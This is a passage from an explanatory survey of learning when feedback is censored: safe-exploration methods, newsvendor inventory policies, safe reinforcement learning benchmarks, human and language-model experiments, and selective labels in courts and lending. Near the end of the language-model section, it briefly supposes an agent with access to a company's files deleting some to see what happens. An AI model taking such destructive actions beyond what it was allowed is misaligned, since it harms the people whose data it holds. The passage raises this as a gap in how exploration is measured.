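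Cohen and colleagues propose a learner called Mentee, which leaves all its exploration to a mentor. It asks the mentor more often when it expects to learn more, and its probability of asking tends to zero. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and may do better, provided its prior includes both the true environment and the mentor's actual policy. Mentee never takes a risk to learn, but it can still enter a trap if it wrongly believes that an action is good. In the method of Plaut, Zhu and Russell, the learner reduces this danger by asking whenever it would otherwise act in an unfamiliar situation.

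A person can also help after a mistake, if the mistake can be put right. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studies robots that learn to recognise states they can't leave on their own, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off a table. The robot learns to avoid these states and asks for help if it enters one. This reduces how often a person has to step in, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that no one can put right.

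### Accepting a limited number of unsafe trials

In *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) try only to discard unsafe actions, not to find the best one. The learner chooses among several machines, each of which works properly with a fixed but unknown probability. A machine is unsafe if this probability is below a required level μ, say 90%. The learner aims to limit how many times it uses unsafe machines.

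If only flawless machines are acceptable, the rule is simple: discard a machine the first time it fails. A machine that works 99% of the time then lasts 100 trials on average. For a requirement below 100%, the learner keeps a running score for each machine. The score compares how well the machine's record fits a reliability of μ and a slightly higher reliability of μ + ε. Each trial adds

- ln(μ/(μ + ε)) if the machine works, which is negative
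- ln((1 − μ)/(1 − μ − ε)) if it fails, which is positive

The learner discards the machine when its score reaches ln(1/α), where α is the acceptable chance of discarding a good machine. With μ = 0.9, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.1, each success subtracts 0.054 from the score, each failure adds 0.693, and the limit is 2.303. The learner therefore discards a new machine after four failures in a row.

An unsafe machine's score rises on average, so it reaches the limit with probability one. Castellano and colleagues prove that the expected number of trials for each unsafe machine is at most

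1 + ln(1/α)/D

where D is the average change in score for a machine with a reliability of exactly μ. In this example, the bound is about 112 trials. If the learner sets ε to 0.02 and α to 0.05, so that it discards fewer good machines, the bound rises to about 1,180.

The expected number of unsafe trials thus stays below a fixed limit however long the learner continues. A learner designed to find the best machine has no such limit, because it must keep testing inferior ones. Staying below the limit means that the first learner may discard some good machines. On average, it keeps at least a share 1 − α of those with a reliability of μ + ε or more, but it is not guaranteed to keep those between μ and μ + ε. If all the machines are unsafe, it eventually discards them all and needs a fallback action.

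A user can calculate this bound before the first trial, since it depends only on chosen settings and the number of unsafe machines, which can't exceed the total number of machines. The user can also check old records for signs that failures are independent and reliability is stable, although a machine may still wear out later.

But the method learns from failures, so the user must be able to tolerate them. Even the strict rule for flawless machines discards an unsafe machine only after it has failed once. In the example with the 90% requirement, a machine exactly at that level may need about 112 trials, of which about 11 end in failure. A machine that meets the requirement can also keep failing indefinitely. This is acceptable for a factory that can throw away defective parts, but not if one failure kills someone.

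### Making every action acceptable on present beliefs

*Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that recommends one of several options to each user. Every option has a fixed value that the learner discovers the first time someone takes it. The learner has a prior for each value and also knows a safe option worth 0. It may choose at random, but in every round the expected value for the user must be at least 0 given everything the learner knows by then, so that no user is expected to do worse than the safe option for the benefit of others.

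Suppose option A has an expected value of 2 and option B has an expected value of −1. Recommending B on its own would break the rule. The learner can still explore B by recommending A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, because the expected value is then 0.

The order of exploration matters. If the learner tries the promising options on their own first and all are bad, it has nothing left to combine with the unpromising ones. It must then recommend the safe option forever, even if one of the untried options is excellent. Bahar and colleagues therefore treat promising options as a limited resource for exploring the others. Once the learner finds an option with a positive value, it can use that option to explore all the rest. For example, if A turns out to be worth 1, the learner can choose A or B with equal probability each round, and it will take two rounds on average to try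 B.

Bahar and colleagues give a fast method that is optimal in the long run, provided that the learner can rank the unpromising options. In this ranking, a higher option must be at least as likely as a lower one to exceed any given value.

The safety condition holds with certainty in every round because it concerns the learner's beliefs rather than actual outcomes. SafeOpt's guarantee holds only with high probability. A user can calculate whether a recommendation satisfies the safety condition, but this doesn't show that the prior is right. Past data can support a prior for a new film, because many similar films exist, but there may be no comparable record for a new kind of medical treatment.

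Even with a correct prior, the condition limits only the average outcome. If the values of A and B both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, about 57% of users who receive the first mixed recommendation do worse than they would with the safe option. The condition could also allow a small chance of death if the learner assigns death a finite loss and the other outcomes are good enough to offset it.

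The myopic shop satisfies a similar condition without mixing anything, and it still learns from stockouts when to order more. In the setting that Bahar and colleagues study, the options' values are independent, so trying one option gives no information about another, and the learner must try the unpromising options to learn their values.

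## Simulation studies of exploration and safety

Most of the theorems so far concern the worst case or the long run, and their constants are often too large to be informative over a few hundred periods. To find out what a policy costs in a particular case, researchers choose a demand distribution, run the policy on it many times and add up the costs. In a few models they can calculate the expected cost exactly.

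### How much the myopic policy loses

Besbes and colleagues calculated how the myopic policy compares with the best possible policy for a shop that sees only its sales. They assumed Weibull demand with a gamma prior and covered horizons of up to 100 periods and critical ratios from 0.1 to 0.99.

The first case is exponential demand, which varies a lot from day to day because its standard deviation equals its mean. The myopic policy then costs at most 0.3% more than the best policy, even when the shop is so unsure at the start that its forecast's standard deviation is ten times what it would be if the shop knew the true parameter. When the forecast's standard deviation is only twice that value and the critical ratio is 0.8, the extra cost is at most 0.15%.

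The loss is larger when demand is steadier. It stays below 3% when the standard deviation of daily demand is about 36% of the mean. It comes close to 10% in the worst case found, where that figure is about 17%, the critical ratio is low, and the shop's forecast is seven times as variable as demand. The myopic policy therefore does noticeably badly only when the forecast is very uncertain, demand is steady and stockouts are frequent.

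An extreme example shows why. Suppose a new product sells the same number every day, but the shop thinks this number could be anything from 0 to 100. An unsold unit costs 4 and an unmet request costs 1, so the critical ratio is 0.2. The myopic shop orders 20 on the first day. If it sells out, it orders 36, then 49, and so on until some stock is left over and reveals the demand. Its expected total cost is about 111. A shop that plans ahead orders 39 on the first day and expects to pay about 78 in total, so the myopic shop pays 42% more. With the two costs swapped, the critical ratio is 0.8, and the myopic shop orders 80 on the first day, when the best order is 83. It then pays only 0.6% more, because it seldom runs out.

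Besbes and colleagues also simulated how both policies learn over 50 periods. With exponential demand, the two approach the best order at almost the same speed. With steady demand and a critical ratio of 0.2, the myopic policy is more than 10% cheaper in the first few periods, because the best policy is paying for large orders. The myopic policy then falls behind because it still doesn't know the demand. They point out that demand in such cases is almost deterministic, which makes this an unusual newsvendor problem.

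Censoring raises the shop's costs more than using a myopic policy does. In the example with constant demand, a shop that could count the customers it turned away would know the demand after one day and pay 40 in total. With a critical ratio of 0.2, censoring adds 38 to this even under the best policy, and using the myopic policy adds another 33. With a critical ratio of 0.8, the two amounts are about 1.4 and 0.25. Besbes and colleagues found that censoring added significantly more cost than the myopic policy in every case they computed. They conclude that a shop may gain more from better information about lost sales than from calculating the optimal policy.

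They also prove that a shop with exponential demand has lower costs when it loses demand records at random than when stockouts hide demand equally often. Suppose one shop sees demand in full on 80% of days and learns nothing on the rest, whatever it orders. Another follows the myopic policy and runs out on 20% of days. The second shop has higher costs even though it gets some information every day. Its stockouts hide the full demand on high-demand days, which are apparently the most informative.

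### Posterior sampling over 600 periods

Chen and colleagues tested posterior sampling on Weibull demand with a gamma prior. As in Lariviere and Porteus's model, two numbers describe the belief: a count of fully observed demands and a running total of each period's sales, raised to a fixed power before being added. A stockout increases only the total, which makes later draws favour larger orders.

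The simulations compared posterior sampling with the gradient method of Huh and Rusmevichientong, the myopic policy, and a method by Agrawal and Jia based on upper confidence bounds. Each policy ran 100 times for 600 periods, at critical ratios of 50%, 90% and 98%. In the reported results, posterior sampling had the lowest average regret at all three ratios and settled on a good order faster than the myopic policy. The ranking was the same with normally distributed demand. The paper plots regret as curves without giving numbers, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

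Part of posterior sampling's advantage over the gradient method and the confidence-bound method comes from extra information. Posterior sampling starts with a family of distributions and a prior, while the other two assume no particular family. Besbes and colleagues rejected a similar comparison, between the gradient method and the myopic policy, as highly unfair for this reason. The result is still useful to a shop that has good grounds for assuming a particular family, but it doesn't show that posterior sampling is better at exploring.

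Chen and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the regret of posterior sampling, but their simulations fall outside that theorem. The initial count of full observations sets the strength of the prior. Chen and colleagues set it to 4, but their theorem requires at least about 27 for 600 periods. The proof must rule out draws in which the unknown parameter is more than twice its average under the current belief, because these lead to unusually small orders. The proof's upper bound on the chance of such a draw is 29% when the count is 4 and about 0.025% when the count is 27. Only the second bound is small enough to rule out such draws in all 600 periods.

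This gap probably matters little in practice. The true chance of such a draw at a count of 4 is about 4%, well below the limit in the proof. The count also rises by one whenever the shop sees demand in full, so at a critical ratio of 90% it would typically reach 27 in under a month. A stronger prior that starts the count at 27 would also take far more sales data to correct if it were wrong. The good results with a weak prior are encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

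### Drawing the hidden demand from a trained model

Mukherjee and colleagues replace the prior with ChronosFlow, a generative model built on the time-series forecasting model Chronos-2. They train it on many earlier sequences of censored sales and then leave it unchanged. Each period, the model completes the shop's demand record by drawing a demand above the stock level for every stockout and a demand for every future period. The shop then orders the quantile of the completed sequence that matches the critical ratio.

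The tested policy differs from this description in two ways. It starts with three warm-up rounds in which it may, for example, order the maximum, which can reveal demand in full. It then completes the sequence several times and uses the median of the resulting orders. Taking the median removes much of the randomness that makes posterior sampling explore. If each draw gives an order of 80 with probability 75% and 40 with probability 25%, the median of 15 draws is 80 about 98% of the time. Some of the method's success may therefore come from the warm-up and good forecasts rather than exploration.

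The simplest test used Weibull demand, 600 periods and the same three critical ratios. The generative method matched or slightly beat posterior sampling that used the correct family of distributions. A myopic policy and an optimistic one did much worse, especially at a critical ratio of 50%, and the difference shrank as the ratio rose.

### Why the studies disagree about the myopic policy

This result comes from a different myopic policy than the one found to be nearly optimal, which may explain the apparent contradiction. The shop that Besbes and colleagues study uses every stockout as a lower limit on demand, whereas the myopic policy that Mukherjee and colleagues test estimates the demand distribution only from days when stock was left over.

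Discarding stockouts makes the shop's estimate of demand too low, and the error grows with each new order. Suppose demand is uniform on 0 to 100, the critical ratio is 0.8 and the shop orders 50. If it discards its stockouts, the remaining demands lie between 0 and 50, and their 80th percentile is 40. Once it orders 40, the remaining demands lie between 0 and 40, so its next order is 32. This is even worse than treating sales as demand, which would leave the order at 50.

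Knowing the shape of the Weibull distribution limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. If the policy fits the remaining demands as if they were a complete record, its order at a critical ratio of 98% settles where stock covers demand on about 97% of days, which is nearly right. At 90%, it covers demand on only about 55% of days, and at 50% the order drifts towards zero. In the simulations, the myopic policy also did worst at 50%. The test therefore shows the harm from discarding stockouts but gives little evidence about the harm from being myopic.

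The comparison by Chen and colleagues needs a different explanation, since they take their myopic policy from Besbes and colleagues. The difference lies in the benchmark. Besbes and colleagues compare the myopic policy's total cost with that of the best possible learner, while Chen and colleagues measure each policy's regret relative to a shop that knows the true parameter from the start.

A small percentage difference in total cost can be a large percentage difference in regret. Suppose that over 100 days a shop that knows the demand distribution would pay 4,000 and the best possible learner would pay 4,100. A myopic shop that pays 0.3% more than the learner pays about 4,112, so its regret is about 112 instead of 100. That is 12% higher and would be easy to see on a graph.

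The best Bayesian policy has the lowest cost on average over the prior, but another policy can beat it for a particular parameter. For example, no policy can beat a shop that always orders 80 if 80 happens to be right. Chen and colleagues tested all policies on the same problem instance, so their ranking could differ from the ranking on average over the prior.

At a critical ratio of 98%, a shop sees almost all demand, so with a correct prior the myopic policy should be very hard to beat on average, and the random draws in posterior sampling would mainly raise costs. An advantage for posterior sampling at this ratio is therefore more likely to come from the particular instance than from exploration.

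A shop that treats stockouts correctly and has a reasonable prior can thus follow the myopic policy in most cases and lose very little.

### When the prior is wrong

Mukherjee and colleagues test what happens without the strong assumption of a correct prior. They use a short horizon of 60 periods, in which early mistakes matter most.

In one test, the generative model was trained on four families of distributions (exponential, lognormal, Gompertz and log-logistic) and tested on Weibull demand. At critical ratios of 90% and 98%, it did almost as well as posterior sampling with the correct family. At 50%, it lost more at the start, but its regret didn't keep growing, unlike that of posterior sampling with a prior based on the training families.

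In another test, demand came from the same family of distributions as in the training data, but with different parameters. The Weibull shape was between 0.8 and 1.2 in the training data and 2.0 in the test, so the standard deviation of daily demand fell from between 84% and 126% of the mean to 52%. A second parameter rose from between 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.8. Posterior sampling with a prior based on the training data had high regret, while the generative method stayed stable.

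These results show how badly a confident but mistaken prior can hurt. They are weaker evidence for the generative model itself. One of its inputs is a Kaplan–Meier estimate that it updates every period and that doesn't depend on any prior, so a simpler method using the same estimate might have been similarly robust. The second test also covers only one set of parameters outside the training range.

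Mukherjee and colleagues also checked whether a model that predicts censored sales better leads to lower regret. They varied the amount of training data and the size of the part of the network that produces the demand distribution. More data generally improved both the predictions and the orders, most clearly at critical ratios of 90% and 98%. Changing the network's size had a weaker and less consistent effect, and better predictions sometimes came with higher regret, especially under heavy censoring. In that case, predicting past sales well doesn't reliably indicate low regret, because those sales don't show how far demand exceeds the stock.

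### Results on SuperStore sales data

In their last experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues used SuperStore, a public data set of retail transactions, and followed a test procedure by Hssaine and Sinclair. They trained on earlier selling seasons and tested on later ones. The procedure censors demand more heavily at lower values of a setting λ.

The study compared two versions of the generative model, one trained only on SuperStore data and the other on different retail data sets. The alternatives included the Kaplan–Meier estimator and a robust method by Hssaine and Sinclair, which protects against demand that past records could not show. The table gives the cost of each method, so lower is better.

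| Product category | λ | Model trained on other data sets | Model trained on SuperStore | Robust method | Kaplan–Meier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 1 | 11.5 | 12.2 | 19.9 | 15.1 |
| Technology | 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 17.1 | 6.2 |
| Technology | 15 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Furniture | 1 | 4.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 | 16.0 |
| Furniture | 3 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 17.4 | 6.5 |
| Furniture | 15 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
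| Office supplies | 1 | 48.2 | 46.9 | 15.9 | 52.6 |
| Office supplies | 3 | 12.7 | 10.4 | 15.7 | 36.9 |
| Office supplies | 15 | 12.8 | 18.2 | 10.4 | 10.0 |

Under heavy censoring, the generative model does best in technology and furniture. For furniture at λ = 1, the version trained on other data sets costs about a quarter as much as Kaplan–Meier. But for office supplies at λ = 1, it costs three times as much as the robust method. The robust method deliberately guards against hidden demand, which may have been large in that category. The same caution raised its costs in the other two categories.

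Under light censoring, Kaplan–Meier matches the generative model in technology and furniture and beats it in office supplies. The generative model trained on SuperStore gets worse as censoring eases, and its cost for office supplies rises from 10.4 at λ = 3 to 18.2 at λ = 15. A shop that rarely runs out of stock would do better to use Kaplan–Meier, which is also much simpler.

The data are real, but the methods placed simulated orders on old records, and no shop carried them out. The tables give no error ranges, so differences of a few tenths may be noise.

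### Safety while a robot learns

Inventory simulations measure cost and usually set no safety limit. Reinforcement learning researchers test such limits on simulated robots, often starting with Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019. In its tasks, a robot tries to reach goals or move objects while avoiding hazards. The program rewards progress and records unsafe contact separately.

Neither reward nor the number of collisions is enough by itself to judge a learner. A robot that stands still has no collisions but earns no reward. A test of safe exploration also has to count violations over the whole of training. If a robot's collisions fall steadily from 50 in its first episode to none in its thousandth, its final policy is safe, but it has collided about 25,000 times by then.

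*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) points out that many well-known algorithms for constrained problems don't keep the learner safe during training, and proposes one that does. The algorithm expands a safe set much as SafeOpt does, but the set consists of whole policies. The learner judges these policies with a model that predicts how the robot moves and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

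For a fixed number of episodes, the learner ignores the reward and picks the safe policies whose results it can predict least well. It then starts to maximise reward. According to As and colleagues, posterior sampling alone doesn't explore this way, because it looks for reward and may never test the actions that would enlarge the safe set.

As and colleagues report that their method earns high reward on tasks that are hard to explore in Safety Gym and RWRL, another set of simulated control tasks, with significantly fewer violations than other methods. Some of these tasks require the robot to learn from camera images. The proof of safety covers a version that models the robot with Gaussian processes, but the large tests use a practical variant. Violations can still occur because the limit applies only to the expected cost of an episode.

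More recently, Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let the robot explore freely but replace actions that look unsafe. Their method learns a barrier function, which gives each state a number that is low where the robot starts and high in unsafe states. On average, the number falls with every step. If it is never negative, starts at 1 and is at least 100 in every unsafe state, the robot has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching an unsafe state.

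In tests on several control tasks, the method reportedly produced final policies that were safe with a stated probability and earned no less reward. But it has to learn the barrier from the robot's own experience, so its guarantees are weakest at the start of training and improve as the robot explores.

As and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring someone to supply safe policies from the start. They argue that safety filters, which correct unsafe actions as they arise, can make exploration arbitrarily poor, because the learner may never take the actions it needs to find a better policy.

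### What a simulator leaves out

A simulation tests policies only against the problems that its designer included. In the synthetic tests above, each day's demand is drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and customers who find an empty shelf still come back. In a real shop, some of them may never return. Low orders would then reduce future demand as well as hide present demand, which could change the ranking of the policies.

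Safety benchmarks count only the harms that their designers chose to count. If a benchmark counts collisions with obstacles but not sudden braking that makes other vehicles swerve, a robot can get a perfect score and still be dangerous. The simulated robot can also restart after any failure, so a fatal crash may add no more to the total than a scratch.

Rare failures are hard to find by simulation. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in 100,000 runs, researchers would need about 300,000 runs without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only for the simulated environment.

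Failed attempts in a simulator also cause no physical damage. Researchers often try many settings of an algorithm and report the one that works best. If they try 20 settings, the published count of violations may leave out those from the other 19 runs. In a real warehouse, whoever trained the robot would have to pay for the damage from all 20 runs.

This also affects the choice of a safe starting policy. As and colleagues suggest that the policy could come from a simulator or recorded demonstrations, but note that simulators rarely match reality exactly. Suppose a policy has an expected cost of 20 per episode in the simulator, and the limit is 25. If real costs are 30% higher, the expected cost is 26, and the robot exceeds the limit from the first episode, before it has explored anything.

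## Laboratory experiments with people and language models

The policies in those simulations follow fixed formulas, but many real ordering decisions depend on someone's judgement. Laboratory experiments show how people order when stockouts hide part of demand. More recent experiments test language models, programs that write text in response to a prompt, as learners that observe only the results of their own choices.

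### People who see sales instead of demand

In *Managerial Decision Making in Censored Environments*, Feiler (2012) reports three experiments about demand that he ran with Jordan Tong and Richard Larrick. They published the research in 2013 as *Biased Judgment in Censored Environments*.

In one experiment, 108 undergraduates watched a newspaper company's sales for 30 periods and saw whether it sold out in each. They knew that demand was normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 and a mean between 400 and 800. The true mean was 575. Their estimates of the mean averaged 568 when the stock was large enough to cover demand in 75% of periods, 548 when it covered demand in 50%, and 530 when it covered demand in 25%. A standard statistical correction applied to the same records gave answers close to the true mean, so the records contained enough information for a good estimate.

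At the lowest stock level, stockouts hide demand for an average of about 82 papers per period. The students' final estimates were 33 papers above average sales, so they allowed for about 40% of the missing demand.

In another experiment, 76 MBA and doctoral students chose the orders themselves. Papers cost $1 and sold for $2, so the critical ratio was 0.5 and the best order was mean demand. Among students who had to learn the mean, those who saw only sales ordered 31 too few on average, while those who also saw demand ordered 7 too few. Always ordering 31 below the mean costs only about 5% more than ordering the best amount. Students who knew the mean from the start ordered about the right amount whether or not they saw lost sales.

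This experiment is also a rough test of exploration, because students who were exploring would order more than their own estimates of mean demand. Students who saw only sales ordered about 3 papers fewer than they estimated, and so did students who saw all demand and had no reason to explore. There is thus no sign that anyone ordered extra papers to learn about demand. They probably lost little by not exploring, since Besbes and colleagues found that deliberate exploration is seldom worth much when demand is noisy.

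Feiler then tested a remedy on 147 MBA students. One group saw only sales but had to write down a guess of actual demand after each period. The table shows how far each group's final answers were from true mean demand, which was again the best quantity to order.

| What students saw | Estimate of mean demand | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and demand | −0.9 | +5.7 |
| Sales only | −38.2 | −36.8 |
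| Sales only, with a guess of demand each period | −12.5 | +12.9 |

Showing participants their lost sales removed the error, and asking participants to guess them instead removed about two thirds of it. The guessing group also ordered more than its own estimates called for. Feiler suggests that these students may have wanted to sell out less often so that they would have less to guess. If so, asking them to guess made them explore as well as think harder about stockouts. Tong, Feiler and Larrick (2018), in *A Behavioral Remedy for the Censorship Bias*, later developed a remedy that is easy to introduce and doesn't restrict what managers may order.

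### Lower orders even when there is nothing to learn

In *Observation Bias* (2014), Rudi and Drake gave 310 students in Norway a 90-minute lecture on the newsvendor problem, then had them play it as a game for up to 50 periods. They told all the students the exact distribution of demand, which had a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 400, so being unable to see lost sales should have made no difference. The analysis covers 269 of the students, and 30 of the other 41 were left out because they ran out of time.

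| Critical ratio | Best order | Average order, demand shown | Average order, sales only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1,270 | 1,081 | 964 |
| 0.25 | 730 | 837 | 690 |

Hiding lost sales lowered orders in both cases. At a ratio of 0.75, this raised average expected cost by 17%, because students were already ordering too little. At 0.25, it lowered the cost by 10%, because students who saw all demand ordered too much. Better information doesn't always lead to better orders when people have another bias in the opposite direction.

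Rudi and Drake's students knew the distribution and still ordered less under censoring, whereas Feiler's students who knew the mean didn't order less. A likely reason is that Feiler's students could enter the mean as their order. Rudi and Drake's lecture left out the formula for the best order, so their students had to use judgement, which recent observations could sway. Rudi and Drake suggest that leftovers are easier to remember than stockouts because they come with an exact number. But the students who saw all demand also saw what each stockout cost them, so the experiment can't separate the effects of seeing demand and seeing the cost.

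In a follow-up, students who didn't know the distribution also ordered less when they saw only sales, although according to the theory for that situation they should have ordered more.

### Which prompts made language models explore

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on a much simpler problem with bandit feedback. In the main version, a model chooses one of five buttons in each of 100 rounds. One button gives a reward 60% of the time, and the others 40%. Each round, the model receives a description of the problem and a record of its earlier choices and rewards. The model doesn't change between rounds, so it can learn only from this text.

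The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with up to 32 prompt designs. In more than 60% of 20 longer runs with the most basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button early on. A greedy program, which always presses the button with the highest average so far, fails this way in about half of runs, after the best button gives poor results at first.

Only one combination worked on this problem. It used GPT-4 and had three additions:

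- a hint that the model should balance exploration against using what it knows
- a summary of how often it had pressed each button and the average reward
- an instruction to reason step by step before answering.

Raising the temperature, which makes the model's output more random, didn't solve the problem. When the prompt asked for a probability for each button, GPT-4 kept choosing all five about equally often and didn't settle on the best one.

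The evidence that the summary was essential is fairly weak. Each run lasted 200 rounds. GPT-4 never chose the best button in the last 100 rounds in about one of the 40 runs with the summary (3%) and about five of the 40 with a raw list (12%). Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, give clearer evidence that reading the record was part of the problem. They showed models a finished history and asked which button had the highest average reward, which requires no exploration. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often answered wrongly, while the newer GPT-5-mini was always right. On harder problems, where the best choice depended on other information that changed each round, a simple linear regression still beat every model they tested. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language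 Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) also separates exploring from using what was found, but within a complete task. It calculates the best reward available from what the model has discovered, which shows how much of the missing reward is due to poor exploration.

### Results with newer models

Models that reason at length before answering do better on simple problems. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several models with people on the same tasks. With two options and ten rounds, reasoning models sought out uncertain options about as much as people did. With four options whose rewards drifted over 300 rounds, these models explored less effectively than people, although their regret was sometimes similar.

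A language model that explores well can explore badly when the options are labeled differently. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, adapted the prompt that had worked for GPT-4. In one version, three options always gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so trying each once was enough to find the best one. When the labels were random strings, the regret of Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was 15% to 16% of the maximum, about the same as for the standard UCB method.

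The researchers then labelled the worst option "Highest" and the best "Lowest". Regret rose to between 71% and 90% for Qwen, depending on the story around the task, and to between 17% and 27% for Gemini. A third model, OLMo 3.1, chose the worst option every time in one story, a regret of 100%. The labels had the same effect as a confident but mistaken prior, since the model didn't collect the data that would have contradicted them.

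Telling a model to explore gives mixed results. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) finds that models often commit early to poor options unless the prompt explicitly asks for exploration. But in a purchasing task in *EconEvals* (2025), neither of two prompts meant to make Gemini 1.5 Pro explore more worked consistently. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) finds that more random output makes choices look more varied but does not change the underlying strategy.

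In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models trained on problems where they saw only the outcomes of their own actions had lower average regret but were more likely to abandon the best option for good, which is the central failure in these problems. Another approach is to have the model carry out an exploration algorithm. According to *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) found that building posterior sampling into a language model can work much better than relying on the prompt alone.

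### Language models that order stock

*Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) compares models' orders with the best order and with people's orders. In one setting with uniform demand, the best order was 225 when the profit margin was high and 75 when it was low. GPT-4 ordered 182 and 175 on average, and people ordered 177 and 134. The best order was 150 lower at the low margin, but people reduced their orders by only 43 and GPT-4 by 7.

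*AIM-Bench* (2025) tests language models in five supply-chain settings, with uncertainty about demand, delivery times and the behaviour of trading partners. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) includes a system in which a formula recommends an order and a language model can change it. In one example, the formula recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units in stock or on the way. The model worked out that several long-overdue shipments were lost, reduced the count to 390 and ordered 210. In another, after demand of 122, 121 and 145, the model concluded that average demand had risen from about 100 to over 130. The paper classes this as overfitting, which means treating random variation as a real pattern.

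It is unclear whether any of these three studies hid lost sales from the models. The lost-shipment example doesn't show whether a model can allow for censored demand, because the records include overdue shipments but not customers who find an item out of stock and leave.

### Two failures that need different tests

A learner can fail to explore, or it can fail to allow for censoring. The designs differ in which of these they can detect.

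| Design | Failure to explore | Failure to allow for censoring |
|---|---|---|
| People estimate demand at stock levels set for them (Feiler) | No | Yes |
| People choose orders and also estimate demand (Feiler) | Yes, by comparing orders with estimates | Yes |
| People order with a known distribution (Rudi and Drake) | No, because there is nothing to learn | Only an effect on orders, not on estimates of demand |
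| Models choose among buttons (Krishnamurthy and colleagues) | Yes | No, because each press shows its full reward |
| Models read a finished history (Harris and Slivkins) | No | No, because the history contains full rewards |
| Models' orders compared with the best order (*Large Language Newsvendor*) | No | Only if the same model also orders with lost sales shown |

How well a model explores is only weak evidence of how well it interprets incomplete records, and vice versa. In the button problem, a greedy learner can calculate every average correctly and still permanently abandon the best button. A model that explores too little might still manage stock well, as the myopic shop does when it interprets its stockouts correctly. Even perfect reading of complete records doesn't rule out that a model might treat sales as demand. Mukherjee and colleagues' generative model does account for stockouts,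 but they trained it specifically to do so.

Researchers could test a general-purpose model by giving it the sales records from Feiler's first experiment and asking it to estimate mean demand. They could then let it choose its own orders to see whether it explores.

### From small problems to long tasks

The button problem has few options, immediate rewards and a history that fits in a short table. Krishnamurthy and colleagues warn that the summary in their successful prompt may have no equivalent in more complex tasks. If an agent has tried each of a thousand actions at most once, a list of the average reward for each action it tried is as long as the raw record.

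Poor exploration also appears in larger tasks. *Failing to Explore* (2026) finds that simple programs consistently beat language models in a range of interactive tasks. When asked to find the highest point on a curve, Qwen2.5-7B often settled near a lower peak and spent most of its remaining attempts there. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) places agents in interactive environments without a task and measures how much they discover. Qwen3-4B reached 28.5% of the checkpoints on average, and training it to complete tasks reduced this to 18.8%. Both models are small, so these figures may not apply to stronger ones.

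Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, tested five frontier models that chose batches of experiments, whose results came from existing data sets. The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning, but their choices stayed close to candidates already in the record of earlier experiments. Removing that record from the prompt restored exploration. A tool that estimated uncertainty helped only partly, and no set-up decisively beat the average statistical method across all the domains.

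A learner can explore too little or accept results with too little confirmation. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed number of noisy, simulated laboratory tests. Three used most of their tests on candidates they had already tried, and a fourth relied too readily on single readings in one setting. A list of untried candidates reduced the retesting.

Failures on small problems are a useful warning about long tasks, but success on a small problem is weak evidence that an agent will explore well over a long one. The failures also don't show how often a particular agent will go wrong, because the models, prompts and tasks differ too much.

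These experiments also measure how well a learner explores, but they set no limit on the harm it may do. A learner loses at most one point in a round by pressing a wrong button, so trying all of them is sensible. An agent with access to a company's files might delete some to see what happens, and would score well on the same measure of exploration.

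## Field studies of lending, hiring and other systems in use

Records of real decisions don't show what the other choices would have led to, whereas researchers know this in a laboratory task because they set the rewards. For example, a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases that defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studies this pattern. A label is the recorded outcome of a case, and labels are selective when earlier decisions determine which cases have one.

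The data for judging a new decision-making system come from the system it is supposed to improve, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. This makes it hard to compare the two. If a scoring program would accept applicants whom a lender's staff refused, for example, there are no repayment records to show whether the program is right.

### What lenient judges reveal

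Lakkaraju and colleagues work around the problem with a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency among decision-makers. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 cases to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 180 fail to return. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 126 fail to return.

To test a program at the strict judge's release rate, researchers start with the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released, since the court knows what happened to all of them. They then remove the 200 that the program rates as riskiest. If 80 of those 200 failed to return, the remaining 700 include 100 failures, compared with 126 for the strict judge. The comparison depends on random assignment, which makes the two judges' cases comparable.

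Contraction can test only rules that are stricter than the most lenient judge, just as a shop can always work out the results of smaller orders but not of larger ones. It also assumes that the 100 defendants this judge detained stay in detention. If the program would have released many of them, we learn little from the test about how it would do on its own.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), which builds on work by Lakkaraju and colleagues and by Kleinberg and colleagues, considers cases in which human decision-makers consistently agree, such as when even lenient judges refuse bail. It proposes adding these shared decisions to the training data where there is reason to believe the agreement comes from expertise. If it comes from shared prejudice instead, the program would learn the prejudice.

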